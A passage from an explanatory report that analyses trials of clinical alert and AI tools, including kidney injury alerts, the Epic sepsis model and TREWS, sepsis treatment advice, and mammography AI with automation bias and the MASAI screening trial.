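Clinicians responded modestly to the alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. But the alert had no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in usual care had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

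### The deaths in the non-teaching hospitals

Two of the six hospitals were non-teaching hospitals, and outcomes among their 765 patients were much worse with the alert than without it. The table gives deaths within 14 days. The teaching-hospital counts and the last ratio are calculated from the published totals.

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
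| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

In *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021), Wilson writes that his team then checked that they had not accidentally swapped the two groups, and reviewed every death in the two hospitals. Patients had died of heart failure, cancer and sepsis, which are common causes of death in hospital, and no cause stood out in the alert group. The halfway safety check took place before these two hospitals joined, so it could not have caught the problem.

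The team first suspected fluid overload, but accounting for fluids did not shrink the effect. Accounting for drugs, kidney consultations, the seniority of whoever saw the alert, or the number of other alerts on screen did not shrink it either. The result for other alerts counts against alert fatigue as the cause.

Wilson and colleagues also suggested explanations they could not test. Alerts may distract clinicians from more important care. Large teaching hospitals may have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch a hasty response to an alert. Or clinicians may feel they must act once a warning is on record, in case of a lawsuit.

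Distraction is not a very convincing explanation, because the team randomised patients and the same clinicians generally treated both groups. If the pop-ups had made those clinicians worse at their jobs overall, patients in usual care would have suffered too. Distraction could explain the gap only if it specifically affected the care of the patient whose chart was open.

The strength of the evidence about the deaths depends largely on how the team analysed the data. They had planned to compare hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before the alerts began at either of the two non-teaching hospitals. That test gave a borderline result (P = 0.05). The team split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so a striking result in one pair is less surprising than its P value of 0.003 implies. Multiplying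 that value by 15, a crude correction, gives 0.045. This is arguably too harsh, because non-teaching hospitals are a natural group, but it doesn't account for the several outcomes the team examined.

There is some evidence that the difference in deaths was not due to chance. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start lowered the relative risk of death to 1.58, but did not eliminate the increase. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had died, the same as in the usual-care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low.

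The non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths with the alert than the usual-care rate would predict, but the teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer. The alert may have killed patients in some hospitals and saved as many in others, but it seems more likely that it had little effect in either group and the differences were due to chance, especially as nobody found a mechanism. The extra fluid drips seem too few to explain the harm, since the alert led to drips for about 4 more patients in every 100 across the trial, while the gap in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals was 7 in 100.

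The paper calls the hospital findings "hypothesis generating" but then concludes that the assumption of minimal risk was wrong. The first description fits the evidence better. Still, a possible 80% increase in deaths is reason enough for a hospital that installs such an alert to track patient deaths.

### More specific kidney alerts

A pop-up that only names a problem leaves the doctor to work out what to do. Wilson's next trial told doctors which drugs to reconsider. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Within 24 hours, doctors had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in usual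 care. Fewer patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died (23.1% against 25.3%), but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

Doctors were already stopping the painkillers, which had the clearest case against them, for 79% of patients without an alert, so there was little room for improvement. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, had similarly suggested that Yale's hospitals, where the earlier trial took place, might already treat kidney injury too well for an alert to help.

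This trial also had a striking subgroup result, which favoured the alert. Among patients on proton pump inhibitors, 27% of those in the alert group had a bad outcome, compared with 31% in usual care. But the alert led doctors to stop the drug for only about 5 more patients per 100. To explain 4 fewer bad outcomes per 100, nearly every extra stop would have had to prevent one. The team's analysis attributed only about 11% of the effect to stopping the drug. It would be inconsistent to trust this subgroup result and dismiss the deaths in the earlier trial, or to do the reverse.

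A fairer way to find out whether alerts help some patients and hurt others is to predict who will benefit and then test the prediction. Wilson's group began such a trial at Yale in 2024, according to the registry record on Syfrah (2016), a website that tracks trials. A model estimated each patient's chance of benefiting from an alert. In one group, the alert appeared only for patients with estimates above 50%, and in the other, only for patients with estimates below 50%. If the predictions are right, the first group should do better.

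The group also tested human advice in place of the automatic advice. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial in seven hospitals in which a physician and a pharmacist reviewed patients remotely and sent tailored recommendations through the record. The American Society of Nephrology (ASN, 2024) reported that several aspects of care improved among the 4,003 patients, but outcomes did not. Clinicians followed only 33.8% of the recommendations.

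The evidence is mixed on whether these failures happen because clinicians ignore good advice. *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (Pharmacy Times, 2026) covers a Chicago trial in which a machine-learning model identified 180 high-risk patients, and a kidney specialist then visited half of them. The visits had no benefit, and clinicians fully followed 48% of all recommendations. The article also mentions a trial of patients recovering from surgery, in which adherence was 47% and moderate or severe kidney injury fell. The two figures are based on different measures of adherence, but low adherence alone does not seem to determine whether a programme works. The surgical patients may have had kidney injuries that were easier to prevent.

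Results from outside Wilson's group are similar. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial of 2,208 patients, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave doctors in Nanjing an alert and a package of recommended care. Treatment changed, but outcomes did not improve. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found no fall in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but more patients had dialysis.

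### What trials of alerts leave out

In all the kidney trials since 2021 that tried to change doctors' orders, the orders changed more than the patients' health did. Most of these alerts would have looked successful if the trials had measured only orders. Most alert trials measure only this kind of outcome. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into medical records. In 60 of them, the primary outcome was purely a measure of process, such as whether a doctor ordered a test. The reviewers counted 65 of the 106 trials as positive.

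Only 15% of the alert trials measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and only 6 of the 106 trials mentioned what other decision support the site already used. This makes it hard to apply the results to other sites. An alert that works in a hospital with few pop-ups may fail in one where doctors already see dozens a day, and it may also make those doctors less likely to read other alerts. No trial reported whether the alert appeared while the clinician was working on the relevant decision or while they were in the record for another reason.

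Of the 80 trials with interruptive alerts, 19 used what the reviewers call a hard stop. They define this as any alert that the user has to interact with before proceeding, so the 19 may include much milder designs than Strom's.

Only three of the 106 trials reported any ongoing monitoring of how the software performed. Strom's team monitored for delayed treatment because the ethics board required it, but a hospital that installs the same hard stop as a routine upgrade may have nobody doing so. After Wilson's 2021 trial, his ethics board wanted extra monitoring for any further study of kidney alerts, while hospitals could keep using the alerts on patients with no real oversight.

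## Sepsis warnings: the Epic model and TREWS

The first step after a sepsis warning is clearer than after a warning about failing kidneys, which often leaves doctors unsure what to do. Antibiotics treat the infection, and delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

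Early sepsis is hard to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a physician who studies prediction software, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often can't be while it is developing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at three hospitals in which chart reviewers, even in hindsight, agreed on when sepsis began in only 36% of cases.

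Software that continuously monitors every patient's record might detect sepsis sooner than busy staff do. But any claim that it gave several hours' warning depends on how researchers defined when the sepsis started. Because sepsis is urgent, clinicians also have little time to check a warning, which is one reason regulators pay special attention to time-critical software.

### From a risk score to an alert

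Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses the record to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a patient's score reaches it.

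Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also flags more patients without it. The better the scores separate the two groups, the fewer false alarms a hospital has to accept to catch a given share of sepsis cases. Researchers measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a hospital can't fix a low AUC by changing the threshold.

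### The 2021 test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside Epic had tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63.

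At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. The PPV was therefore 12%, so staff who looked only at each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who respond every time the score passes 6 would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one who will develop sepsis within four hours.

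Many of the 843 correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays the model flagged. A doctor who ignored all the alerts would have missed fairly little useful information, although a warning system is meant to catch patients like those 183.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

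The objection about the threshold is a weak defense of Epic's model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed even more. Tuning the model might have made a real difference. The Prisma result is only an association, and other improvements in sepsis care could have lowered deaths at the same time.

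### An alert that repeats the doctor's own suspicion

Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, traced much of the gap between the two AUCs to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who ordered them because they suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score.

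The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 adults that looked for this problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used all its predictions. When they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, accuracy was about 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics, which is close to chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, and that the median warning time was 0 minutes.

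Such an alert is harmful if a doctor takes it for a second opinion. She orders a culture because she half suspects sepsis, the score rises partly because of her order, and the alert then seems to confirm her suspicion. Brooke Levitt, the nurse at UCSF, made a similar mistake with the barcode scan.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the original weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

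Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The table shows the results with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last column gives the median time between a correct alert and the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture.

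| Health system | Threshold needed | PPV | Lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

Copying another hospital's threshold could be a serious mistake. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far more.

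Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the new model catches. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches 42% of the total.

The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area, and found no drop when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid,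 a common early test for sepsis, so the model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under three standard definitions, Dutta's team counted sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of the same encounters, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A vendor and a critic could therefore publish quite different figures for the same model without either making an error.

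Over-reliance could make a model look more accurate. The sepsis definition Wong's team used requires a culture order, at least two doses of antibiotics and failing organs. If a false alert persuades a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Patients with untreated sepsis don't count as cases. Wong's team acknowledged this risk, but sepsis rates did not change when the new model was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

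### Counting patients or counting alerts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows how much the counting method matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston. They used Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25. Counting each patient once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. This performance also suggests that retraining is not the main reason the new version outperforms the old one.

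They then counted every hourly prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Part of the reason is that counting by patient leaves out earlier false alarms in patients who later get sepsis, such as an alarm on Monday for a patient who gets sepsis on Thursday. Counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

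Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. Muting after an early false alarm can block the alert that would have come just before the sepsis. Staff who watch the patient closely after the first alert may not need the second, but if they dismiss the first and forget about it, muting removes their next chance to catch the sepsis.

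None of these evaluations measured whether the new version saves lives.

### How clinicians used TREWS

Clinicians responded much better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. After an alert, a doctor or other qualified clinician opens a page that lists the patient's measurements, with stars beside those that contributed most to the score. The clinician then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The same page has tools for ordering treatment.

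TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Henry's team says that clinicians respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from most other systems, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to them.

Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700. Clinicians can confirm an alert wrongly, so this figure isn't the PPV. A retrospective check of the records found sepsis in 9,805 encounters, and TREWS had flagged 82% of these, or about 8,000. If each alert was for a different patient, about a quarter of the alerts were correct by that check, and clinicians confirmed at least 2,600 false ones. Some of those confirmations may have been over-reliance, but in others the clinician may have been right and the retrospective definition wrong.

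TREWS's PPV of about 25% is no better than the new Epic model's at its best sites, but clinicians still responded to its alerts. A low PPV therefore doesn't inevitably lead them to stop reading alerts. The design and introduction of TREWS probably helped. Henry's team interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, where the previous alert had used a simple rule. One doctor found that alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had said the patient didn't have sepsis. The TREWS team met staff before launch, adjusted the alert's sensitivity and added a button for questions.

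Clinicians also wanted to be able to verify an alert by looking at the patient, so the developers delayed alerts until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This loses some of the early warning, but that seems a good trade if doctors would dismiss an earlier alert they couldn't verify. Those interviewed said clinical trials might convince them to act sooner, as might seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

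Mirugwe argues that involving clinicians from the start was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model. The interviews are consistent with this, but they come from enthusiastic users at a single hospital, and the two systems also differ in their data, definitions and support. One of the clinicians interviewed worried about over-reliance, having seen colleagues follow a tool's recommendations and stop assessing the patient.

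### Did answering the alert save lives?

In a companion study, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Roy Adams and colleagues examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Suchi Saria, who led the research, said "we're seeing lives saved" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022).

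The study doesn't establish that a faster response prevented deaths. Mirugwe calls it a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons may also have affected who died.

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis. It is obvious in 500 of them, of whom 10% die, and puzzling in the other 500, of whom 20% die. Clinicians confirm 400 of the obvious cases and 200 of the puzzling ones within three hours, but prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. The promptly confirmed group then has 80 deaths among 600 patients (13.3%), while the rest have 70 deaths among 400 (17.5%). Although the alert has saved nobody, mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group because a larger share of its cases were obvious.

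Adjustment removes the part of such a gap that comes from recorded differences, such as age, blood pressure and test results, but not the part that comes from differences the record leaves out. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient looks septic, or hesitate because the patient also has advanced cancer and a confusing history. Wards that answer alerts quickly may have more staff, who also notice other problems sooner. But clinicians may also hurry to the patients who look closest to death, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

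Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would only show that it is better to recognise sepsis quickly than slowly. Some of the doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have recognised the sepsis that quickly anyway. To find out what TREWS adds, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or hospitals to alerts or no alerts, as Wilson's team did with the kidney alerts, which had no clear benefit. Sepsis is a more promising target because fast treatment matters more, so the TREWS result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial would be.

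### Advice on treating sepsis

Even after a correct warning, the clinician must choose a treatment. Adam Hart's argument with the charge nurse in Nevada, for instance, was about fluids. The main American quality measure for sepsis care calls for giving patients with low blood pressure or high lactate 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about 2 litres for someone weighing 70 kg. Nguyen and colleagues report that recent trials comparing generous with restricted fluids after the initial treatment found no difference in deaths, and that fixed volumes may harm some patients. The alternative is earlier use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

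Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested software that advises doctors on fluids and vasopressors. It finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' treatment and groups them by which of twelve plans the doctors followed next. Each plan combines one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options, and the software recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. This method has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. Doctors give several vasopressors to the sickest patients, so the drugs can look deadly if the matching is imperfect.

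On the records of 6,928 patients, the software's plans seemed better overall than those of the original doctors. They seemed slightly worse in several kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then recruited 228 critical care physicians for a vignette study with six complex cases. Each physician chose treatments for four to six of the cases, including one without AI advice. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They expected the less directive kinds to make physicians think for themselves, which would protect them from bad advice.

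| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Contrary to expectation, physicians did best with the single recommendation, and clearly better than when shown options to avoid. The improvement over no advice could be due to chance (P = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't show that the software helped. The physicians' good performance with the single recommendation needs explaining, because that recommendation was usually not optimal.

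Physicians chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen it, and seeing a good recommendation did not sway them significantly more than seeing a poor one. That looks like over-reliance. But when the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a plan one step away from it. For example, a physician might accept the advice on fluid and add a vasopressor that the software had left out. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a surprising recommendation makes physicians reconsider the case and then move part of the way towards it. One participant reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

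The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. Physicians chose neighbouring plans in 38.8% of cases with poor advice, compared with 25.5% without advice, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, partly because of where the best treatments happened to lie in a handful of cases. The experts' ratings are also a substitute for the outcome that matters, whether patients would have survived.

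The other kinds of advice did not have the same effect. Physicians who saw several options chose one of them more often, whether or not the options were good, and some found opposing suggestions frustrating. Those who saw options to avoid sometimes avoided good treatments. When that advice was poor, they chose one of the options listed to avoid in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without the advice.

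Adaptation also makes overrides harder to measure. Physicians given a single recommendation chose something else 73.2% of the time. A hospital that logged only whether they followed the recommendation would count all of those decisions as overrides, including those in which the physician followed the advice on fluid and changed only the vasopressor.

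## AI in mammography: wrong suggestions and screening trials

Breast screening software is easier to judge than sepsis software. Doctors often can't agree on when a patient's sepsis began, but a biopsy or a clear mammogram a few years later usually shows whether a woman had cancer. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence when the software was wrong, and then look at what the radiologist did.

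Reading mammograms is repetitive. Radiologists read hundreds a week, and only about 6 in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. In Germany and Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software of the 1990s and 2000s marked areas of a mammogram that might be abnormal and left the reader to interpret them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied one such product, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. It marked about 90% of cancers but put an average of two marks on every case. Among 1,000 screened women, about 6 of whom have cancer, it would make about 2,000 marks, nearly all of them false alarms.

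In a British trial, 50 readers assessed 180 cases with and without this software, and it made no significant difference to their average accuracy. Alberdi's team then gave 20 of the readers a new set of 60 cases, which included 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, by marking the wrong place or leaving the mammogram unmarked. These readers recalled the woman for further tests in 21% of their decisions on unmarked cancers. Another 19 readers, who saw the same mammograms without the software, did so in 46%.

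The team added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so it could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly (81% against 90%), which suggests that the groups may have differed anyway. But the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers, compared with 9 for marked ones, so the missing marks probably explain some of the difference.

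When most mammograms carry marks, an unmarked one is reassuring. Alberdi's team thought that a reader might then stop searching early, or might notice something odd but dismiss it as unimportant because the software had not marked it. Some readers seem not to have noticed how many cancers the software missed in this set. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of those thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five thought the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

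*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites several large studies that found little benefit from CAD in practice, and an estimate that it costs more than $400 million a year.

Modern AI is more accurate, but readers still miss cancers that it leaves unmarked. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. Their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

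Readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI even when its marks were wrong. For the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI put three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Alternatively, they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, since every reader did the unaided round first.

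Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers that the AI had missed. The rate of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* that this explains why readers missed those cancers. But the drop seems too small to account for losing almost half of the cancers they had found unaided. More likely, readers often looked at the right spot and dismissed it.

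Taib's team advises vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, since more marks slow readers down. Vendors can't do both by moving the threshold, so they would need a better model.

### The Dratsch experiment

The AI in these studies marked places on the image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested more direct advice, a suggested BI-RADS category. Radiologists use the standard BI-RADS scale to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the category largely determines whether the woman has a biopsy.

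Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all right, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 cases |
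|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI's suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases (70%), so a radiologist who copied all of them would have been more accurate than the two less experienced groups and about as accurate as the most experienced group.

The inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Diagnostic Imaging reports that nobody read the mammograms without the supposed AI, so the experiment can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. If these radiologists would have scored 60% unaided, for example, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40.

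The ten correct suggestions at the start presumably made readers more trusting. This is fairly realistic, since a radiologist who uses a good system for six months will see far more than ten correct suggestions. But the result depends on what readers have learned to expect. In the CAD experiments reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning that the software could fail made no difference, while a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

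Sánchez points out that an error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Such a high rate greatly exaggerates how many mistakes the advice would cause in a year of screening, but not necessarily how often a radiologist would follow a given wrong suggestion. Radiologists who see an error every three or four cases have many chances to become wary. They may stop checking if they see only one a month.

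The laboratory setting probably made the readers look worse than they would in a clinic. Their decisions affected no patient, and each reader decided alone. In a programme with two readers, one may catch the other's mistake, although less reliably if both have seen the same wrong suggestion.

Some of this over-reliance may have little to do with computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy about equally in both cases.

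### Whether experience protects radiologists

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. A smaller study of brain scans found much better protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 scans. The radiologists read the scans with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a healthy vessel as an aneurysm.

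The three residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of these vessels without the AI, but in only 7 with the false mark on the screen. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false findings, up from 9. The three board-certified general radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, which could be chance, and the three neuroradiologists had 19 both times.

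The study had only three readers in each group, too few to measure precisely how much experience helps. Still, the contrast with Dratsch's result fits Sánchez's point that a flagged region is easier to check than a proposed diagnosis. A suggested BI-RADS category doesn't point the reader to anything specific to inspect.

The AI also helped the residents more than the other readers. The residents found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the AI. A hospital that kept the software from its trainees to protect them from automation bias would lose that benefit, so it might do better to have a senior colleague review the scans the AI flags.

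Kim's team did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about misses. Taib's readers also had long experience, but it did not prevent them from making errors when the AI missed a cancer.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised trial found no sign that AI makes breast screening worse, although these experiments suggest it might. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

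The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, and two readings per woman was the norm before, the average fell to about 1.1, so nearly nine women in ten had a single reader.

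| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their row is the most important in the table because they include the cancers that readers missed. If single readers had read less carefully whenever the AI gave a low score, interval cancers should have gone up.

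The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, but only narrowly. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so an increase of up to 18% remains possible. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lund University announces it as 12% fewer interval cancers. In Știrile ProTV's *Studiu*, a Romanian news report, Stephen Duffy, an emeritus professor of cancer screening in London, called the trial robust and AI-supported reading as safe as two radiologists, but wanted more evidence before concluding that it leads to fewer cancers later.

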